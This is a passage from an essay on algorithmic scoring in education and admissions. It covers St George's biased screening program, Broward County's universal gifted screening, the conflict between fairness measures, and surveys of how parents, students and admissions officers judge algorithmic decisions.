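Sociologists have extended these arguments to algorithms. In *Standardizing Biases*, Hirschman and Bosk (2020) describe an "appearance of objectivity that insulates controversial decisions" from challenge. Ruha Benjamin (2019) argues that people promote and perceive new technologies as "more objective or progressive than the discriminatory systems of a previous era", even when those technologies reproduce the old discrimination. Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade (2021) make a related argument about the appeal of replacing fallible human judgment with impersonal criteria.

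Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, note that machine learning sorts people into classes, as bureaucracy does, but in a very different way. A citizen could, at least in principle, read the rule that Weber's official applied and predict the result. A fitted model also decides without regard for persons, but an applicant usually can't work out for herself what it will decide.

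Suppose a college can afford tutors for 100 students. Someone decides that the tutors should go to the students most likely to drop out, rather than to those whom tutoring would help most. A model then ranks everyone by risk, and staff receive a list of names and scores that doesn't mention this decision. When Leila, who ranked 140th, asks why she has no tutor, the coordinator replies that the model ranked her too low. He didn't choose the goal and the data team only made predictions, so responsibility has shifted to the procedure. To object, Leila has to dispute her score. Her better argument may be that the college chose the wrong goal, but nobody is responsible for considering that objection.

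*Protecting Children, Preserving Families* (Scherz, 2011) describes something close to the first two steps in American child protection. Agencies there must keep children safe and also try to keep families together. They adopted risk assessment tools that did not make clear which aim came first, and the appearance of technocratic routine "papered over" this conflict of values, which nobody had settled. The third step resembles what happened at Centennial College, where the director and the data scientist each relied on someone or something else to check for bias.

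The last step is less reliable than the theory suggests. The railways and electricity companies challenged the Corps's numbers. They rarely won, but they forced the engineers to explain their sampling, forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. An engineer who gave only his opinion that a dam was worth building would have been harder to question.

Hirschman and Bosk test this more directly by comparing two scoring systems that institutions adopted partly to reduce racial inequality. One was a child protection tool that scored families on factors associated with past abuse or neglect. The other was the one-page points system that the University of Michigan used for undergraduate admissions from 1998 to 2003. Applicants needed about 100 points for admission. Michigan residents got 10, children of alumni got 4, men applying to study nursing got 5, and Black, Hispanic and Native American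 applicants got 20. The university chose these points to produce the class it wanted rather than deriving them from past students' performance.

The child protection tool spread to more than 30 states and met little political resistance. Hirschman and Bosk could find only two independent evaluations of its racial effects, and both found that it classified risk more accurately but did not reduce racial disproportionality. Michigan's points worked much better for their intended purpose, and by 2002 almost 10 percent of the entering class was Black. But the US Supreme Court struck the system down in 2003, after a hearing in which the phrase "20 points" came up 19 times. The university switched to reading applications holistically, which required 60 percent more admissions staff, and the Black share of the entering class fell to 6 percent in 2004.

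Hirschman and Bosk conclude that numbers protect a decision best when they come from prediction. An agency can defend a predictive score as accurate, whereas Michigan had to defend its 20 points as a choice. This distinction is useful, but two cases can't establish it. Affirmative action already had well-organised opponents looking for a system to challenge, and families investigated by child protection agencies have much less political power than rejected college applicants. Prediction also doesn't always protect a decision. Houston's teachers sued over EVAAS even though it relied on statistical predictions.

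The Michigan case also shows that calculation does not always hide value choices. The point system made them visible, which is why it was so easy to attack. On the same day, the court upheld a holistic process in which nobody could say exactly how much race counted. That process survived for another twenty years, so in this case vague human judgment protected a contested choice better than a number did.

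Johnson and Zhang (2025) observe in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* that the claim that algorithms give special cover to bias had largely gone untested before their survey of American parents.

### What happened when a Florida district tested everyone

There is a strong case for impersonal procedures apart from their appearance of neutrality. Hirschman and Bosk themselves cite a review of 136 studies in which mechanical prediction was on average about 10 percent more accurate than expert judgment. Impersonal rules can also reduce favouritism, or at least the unequal attention that has the same effect.

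Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, studied a large school district in Florida. The district was Broward County, according to *Gifted education program participation and program impacts*, an Institute of Education Sciences grant record for Card's research. In the early 2000s, parents and teachers there nominated children for the gifted programme, and nominees took an IQ test. State law set the cutoff at 130 points, or 116 for children who were learning English or whose family income qualified them for free or reduced-price lunches. Despite the lower cutoff, only 28 percent of gifted third-graders were Black or Hispanic, compared with 60 percent of all students.

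In spring 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a short non-verbal reasoning test in class. Those who scored at least 130, or 115 in the disadvantaged group, could be referred to a district psychologist for the full IQ test. Parents and teachers could still nominate children, and the IQ cutoffs stayed the same.

Card and Giuliano compared third-graders from 2004 and 2005, who had missed the screening, with those from 2006 and 2007. The comparison covered about 78,000 children at 140 schools. The last column below gives the change in the odds that the district identified a child as gifted, adjusted for trends over time. The odds are the chance that the district identified a child divided by the chance that it didn't.

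| Group | Gifted before screening | Gifted after screening | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 3.3% | 5.5% | +45% |
| Disadvantaged (lower cutoff) | 1.4% | 4.3% | +174% |
| Not disadvantaged | 5.1% | 6.6% | +11% |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | +74% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | +118% |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | +12% |

The adjusted increases for white children and for those who weren't disadvantaged were too small to distinguish from zero. Similar schools elsewhere in Florida changed little over the same years, which makes a statewide cause unlikely. The district later cut funding for IQ testing and suspended the screening, and by 2011 the gifted share had fallen back to its old level.

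The disadvantaged children newly identified by the screening had about the same average IQ as those whom adults would have nominated anyway. A fifth of the newly identified children scored 130 or more, enough to meet even the higher cutoff. But they had lower scores on state achievement tests, and fewer of their parents spoke English. Teachers and parents had apparently been looking for good schoolwork and missing able children who didn't produce it.

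The programme seems to have helped some of these children. *How a Gifted Program Impacts Disadvantaged Students* (Card, Chyn and Giuliano, 2026) compared disadvantaged students in the district whose IQ scores fell just above or just below the lower cutoff. Among boys, 74 percent of those in the programme finished high school on time and went straight to college, compared with 46 percent of those who narrowly missed it. The difference for girls, 79 percent against 74, was not statistically significant. Test scores hardly changed, but the boys took harder courses. Gains were largest among boys who had said in third grade that they didn't much enjoy school, and a teacher might easily overlook such boys when making nominations.

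This is good evidence for testing everyone but weaker evidence for replacing judgment with scores. The district already had an IQ test and a fixed cutoff before 2005, but adults decided which children took the test. Anyone who looked only at the test and cutoff would have seen an impersonal rule. Bourdieu and Passeron's point about the children who never enter the examination applies almost exactly. Screening helped because it extended the impersonal rule to the earlier stage, where adults had been sorting children by personal judgment.

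The screening also favoured disadvantaged children in two ways. It set a lower referral score for them, in line with the state's lower IQ cutoff, and it used a test that didn't depend on English. Card and Giuliano acknowledge that both may have mattered, and that results from one district with strict IQ thresholds may not carry over to others. A verbal test with a single cutoff would have been just as impersonal and might have found far fewer of these children.

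### When impersonality is a real safeguard

An impersonal rule protects people from favouritism or uneven attention when it covers the stage at which they occur. Checking this for a gifted programme means asking who gets tested as well as who passes. For a model that ranks applicants, it means asking who wrote the recommendations and who chose the grades that went into the model.

The people who supply the inputs may also have more discretion than is apparent from the final score. A caseworker using the child protection tool had to record whether a parent currently had a substance abuse problem, and so had to decide how to score a sober alcoholic who regularly went to support meetings. Even the Florida IQ scores bunched near the lower cutoff, so Card and colleagues left out children who scored from 114 to 116. Perhaps some psychologists were helping borderline children reach the cutoff. That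 may have been kind, but it would still be the sort of hidden judgment that Porter describes.

Somebody also has to be accountable for the choices in the rule. Florida wrote its lower cutoff into state policy, where voters could see and debate it. Leila's college made a similar choice when it decided whom tutoring was for, but she would have had trouble finding out that it had made one. In Weber's office, she could at least have appealed to a higher official.

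Ruth's dashboard offers some protection of this sort because it applies the same formula to every student. Her adviser can't keep her off the list because he dislikes her or because her parents never call the school. But nobody was playing favourites in Ruth's case, so the protection didn't help her.

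## How can a neutral-looking procedure produce biased results?

An impersonal rule gives little protection from favouritism if its author copied the judgments of people who showed favouritism. This happened at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which used a computer program to screen applicants in the 1980s.

### The screening program at St George's

Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, helped read applications and choose candidates for interview. He wrote the program to save staff work and hoped it would also remove inconsistencies in their choices. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, recounts that he analysed how staff made their choices, then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95 percent correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 it did all the initial screening. About three-quarters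 of applicants were rejected at that stage, and roughly 70 percent of those interviewed received an offer, so most of the selection happened before the interview.

The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that a non-European name could carry a penalty of 15 points, and that women received an average penalty of three. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in November 1986. His later blog post, *A Racist Episode*, describes how he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. He asked Evans to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score went from 19 to 37, a gap that matches the two penalties combined. Low scores were better, so the man would have got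 an interview and the woman would not.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson date the report to December 1986. In 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year, out of about 2,000, may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, instead applies the figure of 60 to non-white applicants in a single year, and IEEE Spectrum puts the number of applicants at 2,500. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had rejected.

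The program's high correlation with the panel did not show that it was fair. If Franglen had written an otherwise identical program without the penalties, and the school had given the same number of interviews, the two programs would have disagreed about the 60 people who lost an interview and the 60 who got one instead, but they would still have agreed on 94 percent of applicants.

*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) quotes the commission's finding that the program "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors". The program may also have made things worse for some people. An applicant with a foreign name might once have been lucky enough to get a fair-minded assessor, but a program that treats everyone consistently removes that chance.

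Several people could have stopped the biased procedure earlier. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. Some staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces during an internal review, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. When Collier asked the dean how the school selected students, the dean said Collier wouldn't understand the program. The school later said it had no idea that the program took account of race, which is hard to reconcile with these accounts. Opacity and respect for data seem to have protected the procedure, as critics of automated decisions would predict, although a manager who wanted to avoid trouble also helped.

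The program also made the bias unusually easy to prove, because its weights were explicit and Collier could change two entries and see the score jump. St George's was probably not the worst offender, since 12 percent of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities and that St George's was caught only because it had put its bias into a program.

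Two later surveys covered by The Independent found medical schools still discriminating against ethnic minority applicants. In one, white applicants were on average about one and a half times as likely to get a place as ethnic minority applicants. In the other, they were up to five times as likely with similar exam grades. Surveys like these can show a pattern across many applicants, but not whether a particular applicant was rejected because of her name.

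### How bias gets in when nobody adds a penalty

Few colleges today would write a rule that deducts points for a foreign name, but a model fitted to past data can pick up similar patterns without anyone intending it. Bias can enter through several choices that look purely technical.

A neutral-looking procedure can produce biased results because of the outcome its model predicts. Kizilcec and Lee discuss a college that ranks applicants by the grade average they are likely to earn. Some groups earn lower grades partly because they have less access to study resources or because some graders are biased against them. A model that uses grades as its measure of success therefore ranks the next applicants from those groups lower. Predicting graduation instead would partly avoid the graders' bias, but the college would have to choose a deadline, and an eight-year deadline would count a part-time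 student who graduates in her ninth year as not having graduated.

A related problem arises when analysts treat past decisions as correct. Unlike a grade, which at least records something about a student's work, an admission decision records what a selector thought of the applicant. St George's is the obvious example, but universities still experiment with models trained on past decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions, where the score that staff saw could depend on which of two models produced it. The choice of model had no detectable effect on any demographic group's chances relative to others. That is mildly encouraging, but the paper acknowledges that models trained on past admissions may still reproduce past disadvantages. If both models learned the same bias, comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

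A procedure can also produce biased results by using proxies for race or class. At St George's, names and birthplaces served as proxies because somebody wanted to know applicants' race. In a fitted model, the proxy may be a respectable measure such as a test score. Education Week, reporting on research into college-success models, notes that average SAT and ACT scores predict college achievement well but are also closely linked to race. Low scores also predict whether students will earn a degree less accurately for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. So a model that gives everyone's test score the same weight may underestimate some students.

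Leaving race out of a model doesn't necessarily remove bias. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) discusses two earlier studies that tried it. At a large research university, racial disparities in dropout predictions largely persisted whether or not the model used race and other sensitive characteristics. In Virginia's community colleges, removing such characteristics changed the model's accuracy by less than 1 percent. The other inputs apparently contained most of the same information. So even when a college truthfully says its model doesn't use race, a student learns very little about whether the model is biased.

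Missing data can bias results in two ways. Sometimes a college has few or no records for particular students. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) warns that analysts often train models on whatever data are easily available, and that these models perform worst for under-represented groups. For example, a college that builds its model from activity on its learning website might have little data on students who share a computer or work mostly on paper. In other cases, the college has a record for every student but lacks the information that matters. According to *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025), campus climate and family support may be particularly important to minority students' success, but colleges often don't collect data on them.

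Missing records can hide bias as well as cause it. St George's appeared to have no problem because its student body was relatively diverse. Younge explains that many non-white students had got in through clearing, the round in which British universities fill leftover places after exam results come out. Clearing accounted for 37 percent of the school's non-white entrants, compared with 11 percent of its white entrants. The share of minority students was also hard to interpret without knowing the share of minority applicants, and the form had no question about race. The commission recommended adding one to help protect minority applicants.

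The cut-off determines whom a biased score harms, because the bias changes the result only for people whose scores are close enough to it. An outstanding applicant to St George's could take an 18-point penalty and still get an interview, and a very weak one would not have got one even without the penalty. A college that lowers its threshold for a red marker from a 60 percent risk to 40 percent will miss fewer students but raise more false alarms. Most of the extra flags will go to whichever group has more students between 40 and 60 percent, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

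### Predicting who will finish college

To measure how much such problems affect predictions of college success, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues trained several models on a national survey that followed Americans from tenth grade in 2002. The survey included over 15,200 students, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Algorithmic Bias Continues to Impact Minoritized Students*. The researchers used those who had attended a four-year college. The models' inputs included family background, test scores, first-year college grades and facts about each student's high school. Success meant earning a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school.

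The table gives the results that Gándara and Anahideh later published. A false alarm here is a student who graduated although the model predicted they would fail. The researchers call this a "false negative" because they treat graduation as the positive result.

| Group | False alarms, as a share of students who graduated | Estimated chance of success for students who did not graduate |
|---|---|---|
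| Black | 20% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 32% |
| White | 12% | 61% |
| Asian | 6% | 68% |

The models were more than three times as likely to predict failure for Hispanic students who went on to graduate as for Asian students who did. They also predicted success far too often for white and Asian students who didn't graduate. None of the corrections the researchers tried completely removed the disparities.

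Most of the earlier studies that Gándara and colleagues review also found more false alarms among minority students. One of those studies compared several sources of data and found this pattern in all of them except records of students' clicks on a course website. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, described an audit of three models that updated students' dropout risk as they worked online. All three were biased across measures that included gender, parents' education and first language.

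As Gándara and Anahideh note, whether these errors hurt students depends on what the college does with the predictions. If it uses them for admissions, a capable Black applicant could be rejected because of a false alarm. If it uses them to offer tutoring, a false alarm gets a student help he didn't need, and the students who lose out may be white and Asian students whom the model wrongly predicted would succeed. But *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* warns that a risk label can also lead staff to treat a student differently and offer less support, and so help bring about the predicted failure.

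The study is limited as evidence about real colleges because the researchers built their own models instead of testing ones that colleges had bought, and the students are now around forty. The gap in error rates is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the models misjudge Black and Hispanic students, perhaps because test scores predict their success less accurately. But such a gap can also appear when a prediction means exactly the same thing for every group.

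### Why the same label can produce unequal errors

Imagine a college with two groups of 100 students. Forty students in Group A will drop out, and 20 in Group B. The college's model labels each student "high risk" or "low risk". In both groups, 60 percent of the students labelled high risk drop out, and 10 percent of those labelled low risk do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who will drop out | 40 | 20 |
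| Labelled high risk | 60 | 20 |
| High risk, and drop out | 36 | 12 |
| High risk, but stay (false alarms) | 24 | 8 |
| Labelled low risk | 40 | 80 |
| Low risk, but drop out (missed students) | 4 | 8 |
| False alarms, as a share of students who stay | 24 of 60, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |
| Missed students, as a share of those who drop out | 4 of 40, or 10% | 8 of 20, or 40% |

A high-risk label is right 60 percent of the time in both groups, so it is fair in the sense that an adviser should take it equally seriously in either. But a student in Group A who is going to stay has a 40 percent chance of being wrongly labeled high-risk, four times the chance in Group B. A student in Group B who is going to drop out is four times as likely to get no help as one in Group A.

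The two comparisons differ because they start from different students. The adviser looks at everyone labeled high-risk and asks how many will drop out. The false-alarm rate is the share of students who will stay in school but are labeled high-risk, out of all those who will stay. Group A has more students at high risk, so the model gives it three times as many high-risk labels. Forty percent of those labels are wrong in either group, so Group A also gets three times as many false alarms. Because Group A has fewer students who will stay, its false-alarm rate is four times the other group's.

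Group A's parents could rightly complain that the model mislabels far too many of their children, and the college could rightly reply that a label means the same thing whoever gets it.

A different model could equalise the error rates, but then the label would no longer mean the same thing for each group. For example, the absence model had the same error rates at the two imaginary schools with base rates of 22 and 5 percent, but a flag was much more likely to be wrong at the school with the lower base rate, so an adviser there would have had good reason to take it less seriously.

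No amount of ingenuity gets around this conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, v the share of its flags that prove right, m the share of its dropouts whom the model misses, and f the share of its stayers who are false alarms. In a group of N students, the model correctly flags Np(1 − m). For every correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones, and N(1 − p) students stay. Dividing the wrong flags by the stayers gives:

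f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For Group A this is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9, or 40 percent. If two groups have the same v and the same m but different base rates, p/(1 − p) differs between them, so f must differ too, unless the model's flags are never wrong or it catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a more general result for scores with any number of levels. They showed that unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, a score that means the same thing in each group can't also be equally accurate, on average, for each group's dropouts and for each group's stayers.

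This affects how to interpret the college-success study, in which Gándara and colleagues used four standard measures of fairness. Statistical parity requires the model to predict success for the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires equal false-alarm rates, predictive equality requires equal rates of missed students, and equalized odds requires both. None of these measures checks whether a prediction of failure is equally reliable in each group. Graduation rates differ by race in the United States, and the models raised more false alarms in groups that graduate less often and overpredicted success for groups that graduate more often, as in the imaginary college. Unequal graduation rates may explain much of the disparity, and misjudgment of minority students may explain the rest, but the error rates alone can't show how much is due to each.

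The impossibility result rules out perfect equality on all the measures at once, but it doesn't mean gaps must be as large as the ones researchers have found. Better predictions can shrink them. A college may also be able to change its base rates, since students drop out partly because of things it controls, such as financial aid or when it offers required courses. It still has to decide which error matters more. For a tutoring programme, the worse error is probably failing to identify students who need help, while for admissions it is probably predicting that capable applicants will fail.

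All these measures also treat the recorded outcome as correct. If someone had audited Franglen's program by comparing its choices with the panel's, group by group, the program would probably have done well, because an applicant whom both rejected for her foreign name would have counted as a correct prediction.

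## Do students, parents and staff trust algorithmic scores?

Some staff at St George's accepted the screening program's rules after its author assured them that the rules came from past data. Critics of automated decisions expect many people to defer to data in this way, and researchers have tested parts of that claim on students, parents and admissions officers. Most of the studies measure whether people consider the decisions legitimate, not whether the decisions are legitimate.

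### German students in 2019

For *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions* (2020), Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 304 students at a large German university in June 2019. The students read a short explanation of how committees fill courses with more applicants than places. They then read that AI could instead analyse all the applicants' data and recommend whom to accept. They rated both methods on a scale from 1 to 5.

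On average, students rated the algorithm 4.16 and the committee 2.36 on whether the procedure was unbiased, and 3.42 and 2.97 on whether the selection was fair. The first gap is four times as large as the second. Students apparently thought an algorithm would be far less biased than a committee but only somewhat better at choosing people fairly. They rated it this way without seeing its data, its goal or any of its decisions, which is roughly what one would expect if statistical objectivity works as critics say.

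The sample was self-selected, though. The researchers recruited students with posters and in person around campus, paid them €5 each, and ended up with too many humanities and social science students. Every student rated the two methods side by side, which may have exaggerated the contrast. All of them had already got into a university. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it came before the protests over calculated grades in 2020 and before most students had used a chatbot.

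The researchers also asked the students to imagine that an algorithm had rejected them. On average, the students rated their willingness to protest at 2.62 out of 5 and their willingness to avoid the university at 2.75. Both averages are a little below the midpoint, so a good number of students could imagine objecting. Students who had rated the algorithm's selection as less fair were more willing to protest.

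### American parents and a shortage of tutors

Johnson and Zhang ran a much better test in November 2021. Their main results come from 4,378 current or former parents on a nationally representative American survey panel. Each parent read about a school district where many ninth-graders had fallen behind during the pandemic. The district could afford tutors for only 15 percent of them. It was considering a model that would be trained on ten years of student records to predict who would fail ninth grade, and would then recommend the current students most at risk.

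Johnson and Zhang had each parent compare the model with one of four methods, assigned at random, that the district was supposedly already using. In the first, counselors chose the students. In the second, parents requested a tutor. The third was a simple rule with cutoffs for test scores and family income, and the fourth was a lottery that gave students with greater need better odds. Like the model, all four took some account of schoolwork and family finances. Parents said which method was fairer and rated how sure they were, from 1 (the existing method was definitely fairer) to 5 (the model definitely was), with 3 meaning "not sure".

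| Existing method | Parents who judged the model fairer | Average rating (3 = not sure) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | 81% | 3.57 |
| Test score and income cutoffs | 61% | 3.17 |
| Counselors' judgment or parents' requests | 54–56% | 3.07–3.12 |

A majority of parents preferred the model in every comparison, but the size of that majority depended heavily on the alternative. The 81 percent who chose it over a lottery were probably reacting more to the lottery than to the algorithm, since many parents explained that a lottery could waste a tutor on a student who didn't need one. Only a slim majority chose the model over people who knew the child. Average ratings were close to 3 for every method except the lottery, either because many parents were unsure or because confident parents on the two sides cancelled each other out. Neither explanation suggests that the public is in awe of algorithms.

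The parents were also divided by education and politics. Seventy percent of those with a college degree thought the model was fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40 percent of those with no education beyond high school. Sixty-two percent of liberals and 32 percent of conservatives preferred the model to parents' requests. Less educated parents were also more likely to favour counselors over the model, but there was no similar political divide. Johnson and Zhang had expected differences by race but found few consistent ones.

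The parents most likely to lose from a system of requests were the most likely to call it fair. The researchers had also expected the educational divide to run the other way. Earlier research shows that well-off parents are better at getting what they want from schools, so they might be expected to favour a system of requests, and poorer parents an impersonal one.

The parents' written answers help explain this. The researchers coded 422 answers by hand and the rest with a language model, which was 86 to 91 percent accurate on answers held back for testing. Nearly all parents wanted tutors to go to the students who needed them most, but they disagreed about who could identify those students. One parent who preferred having a model choose students to relying on parents' requests called it "a neutral party". Another, who preferred counselors, objected that the model couldn't capture what was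 going on in a student's life. When the alternative was counselors or parents' requests, almost everyone who chose the model thought its impersonality made it fairer, while almost everyone who chose the alternative thought this made it less fair. Black and Hispanic parents were more likely than others to see impersonality as a drawback.

These results fit poorly with the theory that people accept numbers because they distrust officials. Porter's engineers turned to calculation to satisfy outsiders who didn't trust them. But a parent who distrusts the school may also distrust its model, and would rather speak for her own child. Johnson and Zhang connect the divide to research on trust in science, which finds that people who feel alienated from large institutions tend to treat scientific knowledge as only one way of knowing among several. Impersonality did appeal to many parents in the survey,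 but they were disproportionately educated and liberal, a group that may also be over-represented among people who write about algorithms.

### What parents did when they learned about a bias

After the parents chose, Johnson and Zhang told them that the district had adopted the model and found a problem a year later. The model worked well for students who had been in the district since elementary school. But it had no grades or test scores from other districts, so it wrongly rated students who moved often as having little need and never recommended a tutor for them. Many of those students came from lower-income families. Johnson and Zhang then asked the parents which method the district should use.

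Before this update, 63 percent of parents had rated the model as the fairer method. Afterwards, 43 percent recommended using it. Of the parents who had rated it fairer, 37 percent now recommended against it. The paper's introduction says that most of them did, but its results don't support this. So out of every 100 parents, roughly 40 favored the model throughout, 23 turned against it, and about three recommended it after first rating the alternative fairer.

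The bias clearly mattered to parents, since support fell by about 20 points after they read a single paragraph about it. But more than four in ten still recommended the system, even though they had just learned that it never gave tutors to a group of disadvantaged children. Critics have this kind of acceptance in mind when they warn that algorithms can legitimise inequality.

The second reading needs some caution because parents who stuck with the model weren't necessarily deferring to it. They might have reasoned that the district could obtain the missing records, or that relying on counselors and parents' requests would overlook even more children. As Johnson and Zhang acknowledge, the update described a flaw in the model but none in the alternatives. To find out whether parents excuse bias more readily when it comes from an algorithm, researchers would also have to tell some parents that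 counselors had overlooked the same students, and compare the responses.

The survey also removed opacity, which is half of the critics' claim. It gave parents a clear description of who was harmed and why, immediately before they answered. Parents are unlikely to get one in practice. The earlier questions about fairness probably also made them think harder about the bias. Part of the 20-point drop may come from comparing two different questions, since a parent can think a method is fairer and still not want the district to use it.

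Among parents who at first rated the model fairer, about 44 percent of those with a high school education or less later turned against it, compared with 34 percent of college graduates. Parents with incomes below $30,000 were about eight points more likely to turn against it than those with incomes above $100,000. Liberals and conservatives reacted about equally, although earlier research suggested liberals would care more.

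So the parents whose children were most likely to miss out objected most. This is encouraging if those parents hear about the bias and can complain. But if school boards listen mainly to educated, wealthy parents, who were more enthusiastic about the model at the start and less troubled by its failure, a biased system could survive without deceiving anybody, because the people with influence don't mind it enough. The survey can't show whether this happens in real districts, since it recorded opinions about an imaginary one. It also can't show how parents would react to a model that rationed something more competitive than remedial tutoring, such as places at a selective school.

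### Students who received a real result

People in both surveys judged methods that hadn't been used to make decisions about them. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) instead studied students at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, in Germany, who were receiving topics for their actual presentations and projects. The final sample was 329 students in 39 courses.

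Students entered their topic preferences into an online tool. In about half of the courses, chosen at random, the lecturer said that AI would assign the topics and that the lecturer would have no say. In the others, the lecturer claimed to be making the decision personally and paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. The same simple matching program, which didn't use AI, actually assigned the topics in every course. In some courses of each kind, the lecturer also assured students that the process was fair.

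Whether students were told that AI or the lecturer had decided made almost no difference to their ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average fairness rating was about 3.7 for AI and 3.8 for the lecturer. Trust was slightly lower for AI, at 3.8 compared with 4.1, but the statistical analysis still favoured no effect of the label. For fairness, the data were about five times as likely under a model in which the label had no effect as under one in which it did. Telling students that the process was fair didn't improve their ratings either.

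Students who were happy with their topic considered the process fairer, trusted it more and felt less outrage, whether they thought a person or a machine had decided. The relationship was very strong, but Esch and colleagues did not assign good and bad topics at random. Some students may have rated their topic more favourably because they already thought the process was fair.

Still, it's a plausible way for people to judge a system because, as Marcinkowski and colleagues point out, an applicant normally sees her own result and not the group's. If students judge a process mainly by their own results, statistical objectivity won't do much to calm those who know they did badly, and a biased process can keep the approval of all the students it favours, who have no reason to look into it.

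Esch and colleagues conclude that universities could use AI for similar tasks without worrying about how students will react. That seems reasonable for presentation topics, where an unwanted result affects a student for only a few weeks, but extending it to grades or admissions would be a mistake. The researchers suggest that who makes the decision might matter more when results are very unfavourable, which their study didn't test. About three-quarters of the participants were women, and most studied social sciences or humanities.

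Other research suggests that students are warier of automated marking. Esch and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jones-Jang and colleagues in which students tended to rate professors as fairer graders than AI. They also cite a 2016 study by René Kizilcec, in which students distrusted an algorithmic grade when it was worse than they had expected, and explaining the algorithm in detail didn't restore their trust. More generally, people tend to accept automation for tasks they regard as mechanical and to prefer humans for tasks that seem to need judgment. This preference may not hold when none of the human decision-makers belongs to their social group, because they would then have less reason to expect a person to understand them.

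This may explain why German students in 2019 welcomed algorithmic admissions. The researchers had described the application process as a merely technical task when they predicted this result. People will probably want a machine to handle admissions if they think the task is to compare grades, but not if they think it is to recognise promise.

### Admissions officers and two competing scores

Colleges often reassure applicants that AI only advises and that people make the decisions. Virginia Tech, for example, recently announced that it would pair human essay readers with an AI-supported scoring system but leave all final decisions to trained staff. Human review protects applicants from a misleading score only if staff can disregard it. Surveys can show whether staff say they trust the scores, but not whether they disregard misleading ones in practice.

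*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes an experiment at a highly selective American university. During the 2022 admissions cycle, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application, with 10 marking the tenth of applicants most likely to be admitted according to a model. Giving some applicants deliberately low scores would have been unethical, so the researchers relied on predictive multiplicity, which means that similarly accurate models can score the same person differently. They built two models in the same way, but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate. For each of 19,545 applicants, a random draw decided which model's score the officers saw, and the officers didn't know which model had produced it.

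The two models gave different scores to 73.2 percent of applicants. The scores differed most for applicants in the middle of the range and least for the very strong and very weak. The average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points on the ten-point scale, and for some it was three points or more.

Yet which score the officers saw made little difference to admissions. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 percent of those shown with their higher score and 4.0 percent of those shown with their lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was small enough to be due to chance. Applicants who had received a 9 or 10 from at least one model had the most to lose, but the score shown had no clear effect on their admission either.

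The researchers did not find larger effects where the models disagreed more, though one would expect them if officers were following the scores. They split the applicants into twelve groups by the size of the disagreement and by which model gave the higher score, and three groups showed a statistically significant effect. In two of those three, applicants did better when officers saw the higher score. In the third, which had the largest gap between scores of the three, applicants did worse when officers saw the higher score, which is hard to explain as deference.

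In this experiment, at least, showing a luckier score didn't noticeably improve an applicant's chances. That is good news for applicants like Daniel, who missed the top fifth partly by chance. Lee and colleagues, who studied the same university's applications, had assumed that such bad luck could keep someone from getting a place.

The result is less reassuring than it appears because the experiment could rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point. When the admission rate is 4 percent, a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter. The officers certainly weren't just following the scores, but the experiment could have missed a modest influence that would matter to applicants.

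The experiment also compared one score with another, never with no score, so it couldn't detect whether simply having a score changed how officers read applications in general. For example, a score might have made them pay more attention to the kinds of achievement that models score highly.

It is also unclear why the scores had so little effect. The officers may have considered them carefully and overruled them when the rest of the application supported a different decision, or they may have ignored them. Applicants with higher scores did get in more often, which the paper takes as a sign that the scores were consequential. But the models were built to predict whom the university would admit, so the same pattern would appear even if the officers had never seen the scores. The distinction matters to a university deciding whether the tool is worth having, though it makes little difference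 to an applicant with a misleading score.

### When staff defer to a score

Other research shows that people can defer too much to a machine's advice. This automation bias includes failing to notice errors that they had enough information to catch. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reviews an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues in which biased hiring recommendations from a language model altered people's decisions.

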